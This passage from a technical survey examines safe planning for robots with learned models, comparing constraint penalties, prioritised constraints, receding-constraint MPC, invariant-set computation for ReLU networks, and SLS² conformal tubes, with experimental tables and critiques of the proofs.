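With a penalty of 10 per metre, the planner drives straight on. Under a least-violation rule, it chooses the small swerve. Under a priority order that puts the person first, it chooses the wide swerve, the only plan that keeps the full distance from the person.

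Raising the penalty above 40 per metre changes the first choice to the small swerve, but no single penalty for both constraints selects the wide swerve. Separate penalties can, for example 100 per metre for the person and 10 for the lane. The choice also depends on how "least violation" is defined. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) first counts the constraints a plan violates and only then adds up the amounts. That rule would send the robot straight on, because the small swerve violates two constraints.

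### Postponing the first violation

The robust cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues uses a constraint classifier that gives only a yes or no for each state, so it can't measure violations in metres. It scores a plan by

c(0) + 0.4 × c(1) + 0.4² × c(2) + …,

where c(k) is 1 if any network in the ensemble predicts a violation after action k, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues use T for the planning horizon, which is eight steps in their tests.

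If all 500 candidates in a round have a predicted violation, the method keeps the 12 with the lowest scores and samples the next round around them. If the last round still contains no acceptable plan, it executes the first action of the plan with the highest reward among the 12, which may not be the safest of them.

With the factor of 0.4, a violation at the first step adds 1 to a plan's score, while violations at all seven later steps together add less than 0.67. Because the factor is below one half, a violation at any step outweighs violations at all the steps after it, so a plan whose first violation comes later always has the lower score. Delaying a violation is sensible if the extra time lets the controller find a way out. But if a car can no longer stop, the rule does not favour hitting the wall at a lower speed.

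### Constraints in order of priority

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) ranks constraints by importance and applies them in that order in each round of the search. Its method, TierCEM, first discards the candidates that violate the most important constraint, then those that violate the next, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate all remaining candidates, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least and ignores less important constraints for the rest of the round. The designer can also include progress towards the goal as a constraint in this order.

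One test of TierCEM used a two-dimensional task in which a forbidden disk blocks a lane, so the robot can't reach the goal without entering the disk or leaving the lane. When progress was ranked above both constraints, TierCEM reached the goal in all 40 runs and violated only the less important constraint, whichever that was. When progress was ranked below both, the robot stopped and violated neither. A penalty method matched these results when one weight was 25 times the other. When the ratio was 2.5, it violated the more important constraint in 1 of 20 runs under one ordering of the constraints and in 15 of 20 under the other.

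In a second task, the robot had to push a block past a similar obstacle, planning with a learned world model and learned constraint classifiers. The table gives averages over 20 episodes. Here, the least-violation method factors in the task only when enough candidate plans satisfy both constraints.

| Rule | Steps that violate the obstacle constraint | Steps outside the lane | Final distance to the goal |
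|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, then obstacle, then lane | 10.4% | 66.4% | 58 pixels |
| Progress, then lane, then obstacle | 54.3% | 3.2% | 45 pixels |
| Least violation first | 0.4% | 1.6% | 105 pixels |
| Penalty, equal weights | 34.8% | 19.9% | 22 pixels |
| Penalty, obstacle weighted 25 times as heavily | 12.0% | 79.2% | 46 pixels |

The order still determines which constraint the robot gives up, but the robot no longer reliably satisfies the more important one. With exact states and constraints, the first rule violated the obstacle constraint in 0.5% of steps. With the learned model, the rate rose to 10.4%, though part of that rise may come from a smaller search, which used 300 candidates per round instead of 1,200.

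The least-violation method was by far the safest but barely moved the block towards the goal. TierCEM ranked progress above both constraints in these tests, so it could choose a plan that entered the obstacle when no other candidate advanced the block. A designer may accept that ranking if the obstacle is a painted lane, but is unlikely to accept it if the obstacle is a person.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also compared errors in the constraint values with errors in the dynamics. Random noise in the measured distances made the robot stop short of the goal. A plan's value is its smallest distance over eight steps, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 at each step can lower that minimum by about 0.5 on average. When the constraint values were exact but the model had the robot's speed wrong by 80%, the robot reached the goal and violated a constraint in three of five runs.

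### Warnings that nothing acts on

Younger's planner has no fallback, so when a plan fails the barrier check, the robot still executes the plan's first action. With margins of at least 0.1 m, about 3% of plans that failed the check were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 0.04% of plans that passed. Depending on the planner, 93% to 98% of violations came within ten steps of a failed check.

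Planners that don't use convex optimisation, such as CEM and MPPI, can give the same warning, because any planner can run its chosen plan through the barrier network. The convex method adds only evidence that no acceptable plan lies nearby. On PointGoal2, the share of plans labelled infeasible rose from zero to 26% as the margin grew from 0 to 0.5 m. The violation rate fell from 37% to 13%, then rose to 43% at the largest margin, because under the stricter check the planner more often found no acceptable plan and carried out an unacceptable one.

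The warning doesn't change the violation rate unless something acts on it, so on its own it is useful only for diagnosis. The convex planner had 12 violations without a warning in 720 episodes. A fallback that prevented every violation after a warning, without causing new ones, would reduce episode risk to about 1.7%.

That figure is optimistic, because a warning counts even if it comes one step before the collision. In a braking test by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, a robot needed 1.67 units of distance to stop but had only 1.60, so it entered the forbidden disk even though avoiding the disk was its top priority. At a lower speed, it needed 0.82 units and stayed clear.

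A robot that stopped at every warning might also rarely finish its task. If 3% of warnings precede a violation within ten steps, there are between about 33 and 330 warnings per violation, depending on how many of the ten steps before a violation trigger a warning. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore asks developers to report both the collision rate and how often a fallback runs. It proposes that the robot brake, then back up to the last state that had an acceptable action, then search again with more candidates, and finally call a human operator. The braking manoeuvre must have passed a check in advance for every state in which the robot operates, which is as demanding as the backup controller that Koller and colleagues require.

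Other responses take less computation but lack such a guarantee. In *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026) use failed checks to adjust the search. If too many candidates fail, their controller penalises violations more heavily at the next step. If all fail, it searches for a few more rounds and then continues the previous plan. Latyshev and colleagues switch to a separately trained safe policy when no candidate matches that policy's average predicted reward and safety cost, or when the planned action looks worse on either measure. Plans still supply over 60% of the actions, so this fallback runs often without stopping the task. However, the same learned model evaluates both the plans and the policy, so an error in that model can prevent the switch.

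## Receding-constraint control with an imperfect safe set

When no new plan passes the safety check, a controller can go back to the last plan that did. In 2023, Lunardi and colleagues built a controller around this idea. It assumes an exact model of the robot, but its learned safe set need not be control-invariant.

The robot is a simulated arm. A neural network estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm could still stop within its limits. The learned set contains every state whose speed is below this estimate reduced by a safety margin of 2% or 10%.

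### How an imperfect set leaves the controller without a plan

A large enough margin can keep the learned set inside the true one, which contains all states from which the arm can come to rest without violating a constraint. But a subset of a control-invariant set isn't necessarily control-invariant.

Suppose the learned set for the braking car follows the true rule, v² ≤ 10 × d, but wrongly excludes every state between 3 m and 5 m from the wall. The car is 16.9 m away at 13 m/s, so it can only just stop. A plan with five steps of full braking ends 6.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s, which is inside the learned set. One step later, a new five-step plan of full braking ends 4.9 m from the wall at 7 m/s, which is outside the learned set. Any plan with weaker braking would end outside the true set. The controller therefore has no acceptable plan, although the car can still stop.

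A common remedy is a soft terminal constraint, which lets the last state lie outside the set but adds a large penalty to the objective. The controller can then find a plan again, but it may choose one that ends outside the set if the other terms of the objective improve enough, for example because the plan arrives sooner. In the car example, a single step of weaker braking makes the collision unavoidable.

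### A constraint that moves closer

The car's first plan reached an accepted state after five steps. After the first step, the car can still reach that state in four more, staying safe until then. So once a plan contains a state in the safe set, the receding-constraint controller imposes a hard constraint that every new plan must also be in the set at that time, which is one step closer at each replanning. The last state of each plan has only a soft constraint. As soon as a later state lies in the set, the hard constraint moves to that state.

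Lunardi and colleagues illustrate this with H = 4:

| Time of planning | Must be in the safe set | Should be in the safe set | Result for the last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x(4), four steps ahead | – | Inside |
| 1 | x(4), three steps ahead | x(5) | Outside |
| 2 | x(4), two steps ahead | x(6) | Outside |
| 3 | x(4), one step ahead | x(7) | Inside |
| 4 | x(7), three steps ahead | x(8) | – |

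If the controller had not found a new safe state at time 3, the hard constraint would have run out at time 4. In the car example, the third replanning also produces a plan that ends in the safe set again, 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s.

### The proof and its correction

In the 2023 paper, a set is N-step control-invariant if, from every state in the set, the system can return to the set within N steps without violating a constraint on the way. N is the paper's planning horizon, written H here. With N = 1, this is ordinary control invariance.

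The paper argued that this property guarantees recursive feasibility. After a plan ends in the set, the hard constraint can move closer for H steps. The system can return to the set within H steps, so the soft constraint must be satisfiable at one of these replanning steps. If the penalty is large enough, the solver will then satisfy it, and the hard constraint can move closer for another H steps.

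*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake in this proof. The proof assumes that successive plans pass through the same safe state, but the constraint fixes only the time at which a plan must be in the safe set, so the planner can switch to a different state in the set. At the m-th replanning, the plan has m steps left after the safe state. Suppose the safe state in the first plan can return to the set in exactly two steps, so the soft constraint could be satisfied at the second replanning. If the planner has by then switched to a state that can return only in exactly one step, the soft constraint can't be satisfied from that state, because it needed to be used at the first replanning.

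The corrected theorem requires a single number K, no larger than H, for which every state in the set can return to it in exactly K steps. At the K-th replanning, K steps of the plan remain after its safe state. Those steps are enough to return to the set from any state in it, so the soft constraint can be satisfied and the countdown starts again. The proof still assumes an exact model, an acceptable first plan and a sufficiently large penalty.

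The learned set for the car shows how much stricter this is. Within the first five steps from states where the car can only just stop, it can be back in the set after three, four or five steps from 8 m/s, after one, four or five from 9 m/s, and after one, two or three from 11 m/s. The car can return from each of these states within three steps, but no single K works for all of them.

The original condition would still be enough if the solver always found a plan satisfying the soft constraint when one existed. Suppose the countdown ran out with the system in a safe state c, from which it can return to the set in m steps. At the m-th replanning, a plan through c would have had exactly m steps left to return, so the solver must have missed it. A solver that only makes small adjustments to the previous plan can easily miss such a plan, because finding it may require switching to a different safe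 state. Under the corrected condition, the solver can keep the safe state it already has.

A controller can also avoid the problem by testing every step of the plan. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that solves H planning problems in parallel, each requiring a different step of the plan to lie in the safe set. The controller then uses the solution whose safe state is furthest ahead. In 2026, Lunardi and colleagues proved recursive feasibility for this version under a weaker condition. For some number r below H, every state that can reach the set in r steps must also be able to reach it in a larger number of steps, up to H. Setting r = 0 gives the original condition from 2023.

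### Aborting the task

Nobody can verify any of these conditions for a typical learned set, so the controller also needs a fallback. Suppose its last acceptable plan ends in a state z in the learned set, and it then finds no new plan. The controller keeps following the stored plan towards z, including the actions after the first, which ordinary MPC would discard. At each step it tries to find a new plan. Meanwhile, a second processor computes a path from z to a standstill. If the robot reaches z without a new plan, it follows this path.

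Lunardi and colleagues prove that a controller with a hard terminal constraint and this fallback never violates a constraint, under the following conditions:

- The learned set lies inside the true one.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the number of steps to a standstill.
- The second processor finishes before the robot reaches z.
- The model is exact, and there are no disturbances.

The proof is short. The states on the way to z have already passed the constraint check. Since z is in the true set, a safe path from z to a standstill exists, and the second processor finds it in time. Once at rest, the robot can stay there. The proof doesn't require the learned set to be invariant in any sense.

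Under these conditions, the per-step and episode risks are both zero. If the learned set contains even a few states from which the arm can't stop, the lemma gives no bound on either risk. Calibration on held-out data could at best show that the first condition holds with a certain probability.

Following a stored plan also removes the correction that replanning provides. For example, a car on the wet road starts at 10 m/s and follows five stored steps of full braking. Its brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, so it ends up half a metre further along and 1 m/s faster than planned. It is therefore not at z, where the path to a standstill starts. Koller and colleagues' stored plans already allow for such errors.

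The receding constraint gives the second processor less time to compute the path. When the countdown runs out, the safe state is one step ahead, so the processor has only one time step to finish.

### Tests on simulated arms

In the 2023 tests, a three-joint arm had to move its first joint to a target just inside that joint's limit. The controllers planned 35 steps ahead, with each step lasting 5 ms. Lunardi and colleagues ran each controller from the same 100 starting positions. The number of completed tasks was the same with both safety margins.

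| Controller | Completed | Aborted, 2% margin | Violations, 2% margin | Aborted, 10% margin | Violations, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal constraint, with abort | 70 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| Hard terminal constraint, with abort | 70 | 8 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with abort | 77 | 18 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

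The soft constraint alone prevented no violations. Adding the abort prevented many, and the receding constraint completed the most tasks with the fewest violations. However, three violations in only 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%.

The lemma covers the controller with the hard terminal constraint, but that controller still violated a constraint in 22 runs. Its second processor took at most 0.10 s, which was fast enough, so a likely cause is that the learned set wasn't entirely inside the true one. The drop to nine violations with the larger margin supports this. The solver may also have contributed, because it ran only one iteration per time step and could return plans that didn't fully satisfy the constraints.

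The simulation result for the receding constraint assumes that the path to a standstill is computed within one 5 ms step. The computation actually took up to 0.08 s, so a real arm would have kept moving for up to 15 more steps before the path was ready.

Fontanari and colleagues repeated the task with 500 runs per controller. With a 2% margin, the parallel version violated a constraint in 13.4% of runs, and 91% of its attempts to abort failed. With a 15% margin, those rates were 1.8% and 37%. The receding version with a 2% margin violated a constraint slightly less often than the parallel version, and 65% of its attempts to abort failed.

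These failures may be another case of the selection effect, because the planner tends to run out of acceptable plans near the edge of the set. At the 2% margin, the parallel version started its aborts with the first joint closer to its limit than the receding version did. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that this is why the parallel version had a higher failure rate.

### A faster abort and a larger arm

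The controller in the 2026 paper largely removes the timing problem. It computes a path to a standstill in 1.7 ms on average, and 99.8% of 423 computations took less than one 5 ms step. Lunardi and colleagues made this possible by restricting the safe set to states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps. A smaller limit would speed up the computation further but shrink the set.

The experiments used a simulated commercial arm with four moving joints. The arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground, and each controller had 400 runs per setting. With a 15-step plan and no terminal constraint, almost 70% of runs ended in a violation. With a 45-step plan and a safety margin above 30%, the receding-constraint controller had violations in fewer than 2% of runs.

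A controller that required every plan to end at rest had no violations. Its cost was more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15% to 18% for the controllers that used the learned set. The simpler controller may be the better choice for a task where slow movement is acceptable.

Lunardi and colleagues also measured how far their learned sets were from meeting the theorems' conditions. They sampled 100,000 states near the edge of each set and recorded how often a solver failed to find the required return to the set.

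| Required property | Failures, four joints | Failures, five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control invariance | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Return in exactly K steps, for the receding constraint | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Return within the horizon, the original condition | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Condition for parallel constraints | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The theorems require zero failures, so none of them applies to these sets. The corrected condition for the receding constraint removes only about a quarter of the failures of ordinary invariance, while the condition for parallel constraints removes at least 90% of them.

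None of the proofs covers model error. Lunardi and colleagues tested its effect by randomly changing the mass properties of the simulated arm without updating the controller, and violations increased with the size of the change. To compensate, they manually made the simulated joint limits and obstacle constraints slightly looser than those used by the controller. With model errors of up to 10% and small tolerances, the receding and parallel versions had about 10% fewer violations than the other controllers, with or without a terminal constraint.

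In a hardware test, a six-joint arm followed a box held by a person, who deliberately led the arm towards obstacles. The recorded run had no violations. Joint friction interfered with accurate feedback, so the planner started each new plan from its previous prediction instead of the measured position, and the arm's built-in controller tracked the planned positions. The test therefore shows that the planner can run on a real robot, but not that its replanning corrects for model error.

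### Computing an invariant set for a neural network

Another approach is to compute a set guaranteed to be control-invariant for the learned model. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for deterministic networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Their method starts with all states that satisfy the constraints and removes any state from which the system can't stay within the remaining set. It can be applied to the cart from the learning MPC example, which moves by its current speed at each step and can then change that speed by 1. If the distance to the wall ranges from 0 to 6 and the speed from 0 to 3, there are 28 states.

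The first round removes the six states from which the cart hits the wall in the next step, such as (1,2). The second round removes (2,2), (3,3) and (4,3), because every action from them leads to a state already removed. The third round removes (5,3) for the same reason. The fourth round removes nothing, so the remaining 18 states form a control-invariant set.

A real system has infinitely many states, so Li and colleagues divide the state space into boxes. They keep a box only if they can find one action that takes every state in it into the remaining set. To find such an action, they solve an optimisation problem with linear constraints and binary variables that indicate whether each network unit is active. If a box fails, they split it into smaller boxes, down to a chosen minimum size, and discard any box of that size that still fails.

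The procedure always ends after a finite number of rounds, with either a control-invariant set or an empty one. The result may be smaller than the largest possible set, because the method overestimates the range of states a box can lead to and requires the same action for the whole box. The method also stores a safe action for each box, so unlike a safe-set classifier, it provides a backup controller. Li and colleagues show that an MPC that keeps its predicted states in this set is recursively feasible for the network model.

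The main obstacle is the number of boxes. With 20 intervals per variable, a system with a position and a speed needs 400 boxes. The arm with four moving joints has eight state variables and would need 25.6 billion. By comparison, Lunardi and colleagues generated the training data for this arm's learned set in about ten hours on a 32-core machine. LS3's latent state has 32 numbers, so even two intervals for each would give over 4 billion boxes.

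Each check can also take a lot of computation. The optimisation problem needs three binary variables per ReLU unit, so a network with two hidden layers of 256 units would need 1,536, plus others to describe the target set. The number of variables grows linearly with network size, but in the worst case the solving time can grow exponentially.

Even when the computation is feasible, the set is invariant only for the network, so a network trained on a dry road would still certify states from which the car can't stop on a wet road.

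## SLS², calibrated classifiers with robust planning

Certifying a whole control-invariant set takes too many boxes in a latent space, so SLS² (Safe Latent Space System Level Synthesis) certifies only a tube around a single plan. Each time it plans, it computes a tube wide enough to contain every state that the model's errors could lead to, and a constraint classifier must then accept the whole tube. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) sizes the tube with conformal prediction and plans it with system level synthesis.

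In the SLS² safety tests, an encoder turns each camera image into a latent vector of 5 or 12 numbers. The planner's state also includes the change in this vector since the previous image, to capture speed. A small network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The encoder is trained to predict later latent vectors, rather than to reconstruct images as in LS3, and an extra loss term gives the vectors a roughly normal distribution.

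The constraint classifier trains on equal numbers of violating and non-violating images. A simulator renders these images from chosen configurations and labels them, so the robot doesn't have to crash to produce the violating ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model's errors on nine held-out predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 cm. If these errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking by size. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which would put it below the eighth recorded error, 9 cm. A margin of 9 cm therefore covers the next error with at least 80% probability.

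In general, a designer sorts n calibration scores by size, chooses a permitted miss probability a, and uses as the threshold the score with rank

(n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

A new exchangeable score exceeds this threshold with probability at most a. This holds for any model and any error distribution, but a poor model gets a wider margin. "Split" refers to dividing the data into one part for training and another for calibration. Without this division, the margin would be too small, because a network's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data.

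With only nine errors, a miss probability of 5% is out of reach. The formula gives rank 10, which does not exist, and the threshold becomes infinite. A finite threshold requires

n ≥ 1/a − 1.

SLS² divides a plan's permitted failure probability δ equally among its H steps (Nath and colleagues write T for this horizon). If a 40-step plan may fail with probability 5%, each step may fail with probability 0.05/40 = 0.125%. The planner then needs at least 1/0.00125 − 1 = 799 calibration transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. With exactly 799, the threshold is the largest score, so the single worst transition determines the width of every tube.

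The 0.125% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have collected, and one particular set of 799 may happen to contain no large errors. If the errors are independent, the true miss rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the permitted rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.125%, a designer would need to use the largest error from about 2,400 transitions.

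### What SLS² calibrates

The classifier gives positive scores to states it labels safe and negative scores to those it labels violations. Nath and colleagues set its threshold η using only held-out images that show violations. Each of these images gets a calibration score of 0 if the classifier labels it a violation, and keeps its positive classifier score if the classifier wrongly labels it safe.

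Suppose there are 999 violating images and the permitted miss rate is 5%, so that η is the 950th smallest calibration score. If the classifier mistook 69 images for safe ones, the other 930 have a score of 0, and η is the 20th smallest of the 69 positive scores. The planner accepts only states that score at least η. Of the 999 images, 49 score above η, which is just under 5%.

The calibration score for the prediction error compares each error with its expected spread. For a one-dimensional state, the score would be the squared error divided by the squared spread, so a spread of 0.1 and a calibrated threshold of 9 would give an error set of ±0.3. For a state with more dimensions, the set is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from an estimated covariance matrix and whose size comes from the calibration.

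SLS² also uses conformal prediction to define the region of familiar latent states, an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. The whole tube must stay inside this ellipsoid, which keeps the planner away from states where the calibrated errors may no longer apply. This check considers only the state, while Seo and colleagues' check for unfamiliar situations also considers the action.

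### A plan with a tube around it

System level synthesis plans a sequence of actions together with a rule for correcting them. Let ζ(k) be the planned state at step k and v(k) the planned action. The model error at step k is E(k) w(k), where the matrix E(k) comes from the calibrated error set and w(k) is an unknown disturbance of length at most 1. After each step, the controller can work out the disturbance by comparing the observed state with the predicted one. The planned rule is

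u(k) = v(k) + Φu(k,0) w(0) + … + Φu(k,k−1) w(k−1),

and the resulting state is

s(k) = ζ(k) + Φs(k,0) w(0) + … + Φs(k,k−1) w(k−1).

The matrix Φu(k,j) describes how the action at step k responds to the disturbance at step j, and Φs(k,j) describes how that disturbance affects the state at step k. The tube at step k contains every state that this formula can produce.

Wabersich and colleagues' safety filter uses a single feedback matrix K, which the designer fixes in advance. Optimising K together with the plan would be difficult, because later states depend on products of K with itself. The matrices Φu and Φs enter a linearised model linearly, so the planner can choose a separate response to every disturbance. SLS² uses the solver from *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026), which runs on a graphics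 processor and alternates between improving the plan and the responses.

In a one-dimensional example, the model predicts s(k+1) = s(k) + u(k) and the calibrated error is at most 0.1 per step. Without feedback, the errors can add up to 0.3 after three steps. If the planned feedback halves the existing deviation at every step, the latest error still contributes up to 0.1, the one before it up to 0.05 and the first up to 0.025, so after three steps the tube extends 0.175 to each side of the plan.

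The planner then converts this width into a drop in classifier score, using the classifier's slope at the planned state. If the score falls by 2 for each unit of movement, it can fall by 2 × 0.175 = 0.35 within the tube. With η = 0.4, the planned state must therefore score at least 0.75. Without feedback, it would need 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. Feedback uses part of the action range, so the planner also tightens the limits on the planned actions.

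This slope provides what a bare classifier score lacks, an estimate of how far the state can move before the classifier would reject it.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The theorem states that

P(all states and actions stay in their tubes for the whole plan) ≥ 1 − δ.

It requires three conditions:

- At each step, the score of the real prediction error is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
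- The disturbance set used by the planner contains the calibrated error set at the state and action that actually occur.
- The feedback rule keeps the linearised system in the tube under every disturbance in that set.

In the proof, conformal prediction ensures that the error at each step leaves its calibrated set with probability at most δ/H. Adding these probabilities over the H steps shows that the chance of any error leaving its set is at most δ, even if the errors depend on each other. If every error stays in its set, which the planner accounts for, the feedback keeps the system in the tube.

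The planner computes the disturbance set at the planned state, but the condition refers to the real state. This makes no difference on two of the three test tasks, because Nath and colleagues use the same covariance matrix everywhere. On the third, Reacher, a network predicts a different covariance for each state and action, and nothing ensures that the set at the planned state is large enough. SLS² builds on the combination of conformal prediction and system level synthesis introduced in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026). That paper accounts for the difference between the planned and real states with an extra failure probability that grows with the width of the tube.

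### Linearisation error

The proof in the appendix treats the learned model as if it were linear near the plan. With Δs and Δu for the deviations from the planned state and action, the real deviation follows

Δs(k+1) = A(k) Δs(k) + B(k) Δu(k) + r(k) + model error.

Here r(k) is the part of the network's prediction that the linear approximation leaves out. The proof omits this term and concludes that if the model errors are within their sets, the linearised system could have produced the run. That generally holds only if r(k) is zero.

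A complete proof needs a bound on the linearisation error r(k). *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) bounds each component of r(k) by μ × d², where d is the largest deviation from the plan in any state or action variable and μ is half the maximum curvature of the model. If μ = 1 and d = 0.2, the linearisation error can reach 0.04. If the tube was built only for a model error of ±0.05, the combined error can reach 0.09, almost twice what the tube allows for.

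This error can't be added at the end because a wider tube allows larger deviations, which increase the linearisation error and widen the tube again. Leeman and colleagues therefore make the permitted deviation at each step a variable of the planning problem and prove by induction over the steps that the real deviation never exceeds it.

Their method takes more computation than SLS². In a satellite example with seven state variables, computing a single ten-step plan took 4.45 s. Estimating μ from 10,000 random samples took another 444 s, and the estimate may miss the true maximum. SLS² handles up to 24 state variables in under a second.

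Fang and Chou acknowledge that they don't formally consider linearisation error, and note that a designer could include it, though the plans would be more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues leave it out of their implementation because it was small in their experiments. It may be small for SLS² too, but even then 1 − δ is an approximation whose error nobody has bounded.

To save time, the SLS² solver also linearises the model only once per control step instead of repeating this until the plan stops changing. The planned states may therefore differ slightly from the network's predictions for the planned actions. Fang and Chou expect later replanning to correct such errors.

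### What replanning changes

Theorem 1 covers a robot that follows one plan and its feedback rule for all H steps. SLS² executes only the first action and then plans again from the new image. Wabersich and colleagues kept their guarantee through replanning by carrying the nominal state forward, but SLS² restarts every plan at the measured latent state.

Srinivasan and colleagues show that if the robot carries out a whole plan, its failure probability is at most the sum of the risks at all steps of that plan. If the robot replans after every step, the bound is the sum of the first-step risks of all the plans. With δ = 5% and H = 40, each first step adds 0.125%, so the bound for a 100-step episode is 12.5%. To lower it to 5%, a designer would have to permit only 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 calibration transitions.

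Replanning also helps the proof. Each plan starts exactly at the measured state, so the deviation and the model's linearisation error are both zero at the first step, and the planner computes the error set at the real state. If the solver has converged, neither linearisation nor the choice of state for the error set leaves a gap in the bound on that step.

But the sum covers an episode only if the planner finds an acceptable plan every time. The planning problem in SLS² has no terminal constraint and no safe-set classifier, and Theorem 1 doesn't show that a new plan will exist. On Reacher, the tube covers five steps, or a tenth of a second at the rate of the recorded runs. As in the braking car example, a controller that looks such a short time ahead can make a collision unavoidable while every step still looks safe. SLS² looks further ahead with a sampling planner that supplies a reference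 path. On Reacher, this planner looks 60 steps ahead and penalises predicted violations, but it gives no guarantee.

Nath and colleagues set the permitted miscoverage for the error bound to 10% on Reacher and on the block-moving task Cube, and to 40% on the rope-handling task Rope. They don't specify whether these levels apply to a single step or to a whole plan.

| Task | Steps in the tube | Permitted miscoverage | Minimum containment for one plan, if the level is per step | Replanning steps until the summed risk reaches 100%, if the level is per plan |
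|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Cube | 10 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| Rope | 10 | 40% | 0% | 25 |

The recorded runs last up to 100 steps on Reacher and Cube and about 80 on average on Rope. Under either reading, these settings give no useful bound for episodes this long.

### Whether the calibration data match the planner's runs

The calibration transitions come from the same kind of recorded runs as the training data. A trained policy produced them for Reacher, a scripted planner for Cube, and a program that moved the arms along random paths for Rope. Nath and colleagues argue that these transitions resemble those that SLS² encounters, which would make the errors exchangeable. But SLS² chooses actions by optimising over the learned model, which tends to favour actions for which the model is too optimistic.

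The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but the appendix says they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the models were trained on the same transitions, the recorded errors, and therefore the tubes, are too small.

After using half of the data to estimate the covariance, Nath and colleagues had 100,000 calibration transitions for Reacher, 49,400 for Cube and 40,000 for Rope. These are large samples, but transitions from the same run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. At 80 steps per run, the 40,000 Rope transitions could come from only 500 runs.

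Srinivasan and colleagues tested the earlier method on a simulated car. While the car stayed in its training region, the prediction error was inside the calibrated set in more than 99.33% of steps, as intended. When they moved the task outside that region and changed how the car steered there, the first errors fell outside the set. Their method gives more weight to calibration data near the planned state and adds new data as the car drives, and the errors gradually returned to the set.

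### From the tube to the real constraint

A state inside the tube satisfies the classifier but may still violate the real constraint. The conformal threshold limits how often the classifier accepts a violating image drawn from the same source as the calibration images. Nath and colleagues sampled those images from chosen ranges of configurations, whereas the planner picks states that bring the robot to its goal quickly, so the limit may not hold for the states it picks.

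In the Rope task, two arms have to carry a rope over a bump on the table. Suppose a tenth of the violating images show the rope just touching the top of the bump, and the classifier misses half of these but detects every deeper contact. The classifier then misses 5% of all violations and meets a 5% limit. A planner that looks for the shortest path will skim the top of the bump, where the classifier misses half of the violations.

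The 5% can't be added to the tube's failure probability δ either, because the 5% is a share of violating images and δ is a probability per plan.

The tightening adds another approximation by treating the classifier's score as linear across the tube. This is exact on Cube, where the classifier is a linear function of the latent vector. On Reacher and Rope, the classifier is a small neural network, whose score can fall faster than the slope at the planned state indicates. SLS² has no term for this error in its constraint, although Srinivasan and colleagues include one in theirs.

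If the encoder gave violating and safe images nearly the same latent vectors, calibration would still limit missed violations, as in Kim and colleagues' pouring test. But η would rise until the planner would reject almost every state.

### Safety rates in simulation

Nath and colleagues ran 35 trials per task with random starts and goals:

- In Reacher, a two-joint arm must reach a target position without folding its second link back close to the first.
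- In Cube, a robot arm moves a block it has already grasped and must keep its gripper below 9 cm.
- In Rope, neither the bump nor the shape of the rope is available to the planner except through images.

The table gives the share of runs without a violation. For Cube and Rope, it also gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation.

| Planner | Reacher, safe | Cube, safe | Cube, safe and at goal | Rope, safe | Rope, safe and at goal |
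|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 94.29% | 100% | 88.57% |
| Without tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 27.78% | 69.44% | 61.11% |
| Without tubes or familiar region | 100% | 25.00% | 22.22% | 77.78% | 69.44% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37.14% | 37.14% |
| Penalty for distance from stored safe states | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57.15% | 57.15% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.29% | 54.29% |

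The version without tubes uses the same model, classifier threshold and settings as SLS², so the comparison isolates the effect of the tubes. On Cube and Rope, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. On Reacher, the classifier constraint was enough by itself. The familiar region made no clear difference, since the two versions without tubes had the same results on Reacher and differed by only two runs on Cube and three on Rope.

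The tubes add little computing time. Planning a step took 0.36 s on Reacher with or without them, and 0.65 s instead of 0.60 s on Rope. All these times are longer than the interval between recorded steps, which was 0.02 s on Reacher and 0.05 s on the other two tasks, so the planner is too slow to control a moving robot at those rates, although a simulation can pause for it. The tubes also made the planner more cautious on Rope, where it failed to reach the goal in 4 of 35 runs, while the planner without safety constraints always reached it.

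Nath and colleagues trained the latent safety filter on their own world model, and it failed on two of the three tasks. They report that on Rope, its value function didn't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. The penalty for distance from stored safe states resembles SAVED's safe set, except that a planner can still choose a path that incurs the penalty if the path is otherwise good enough.

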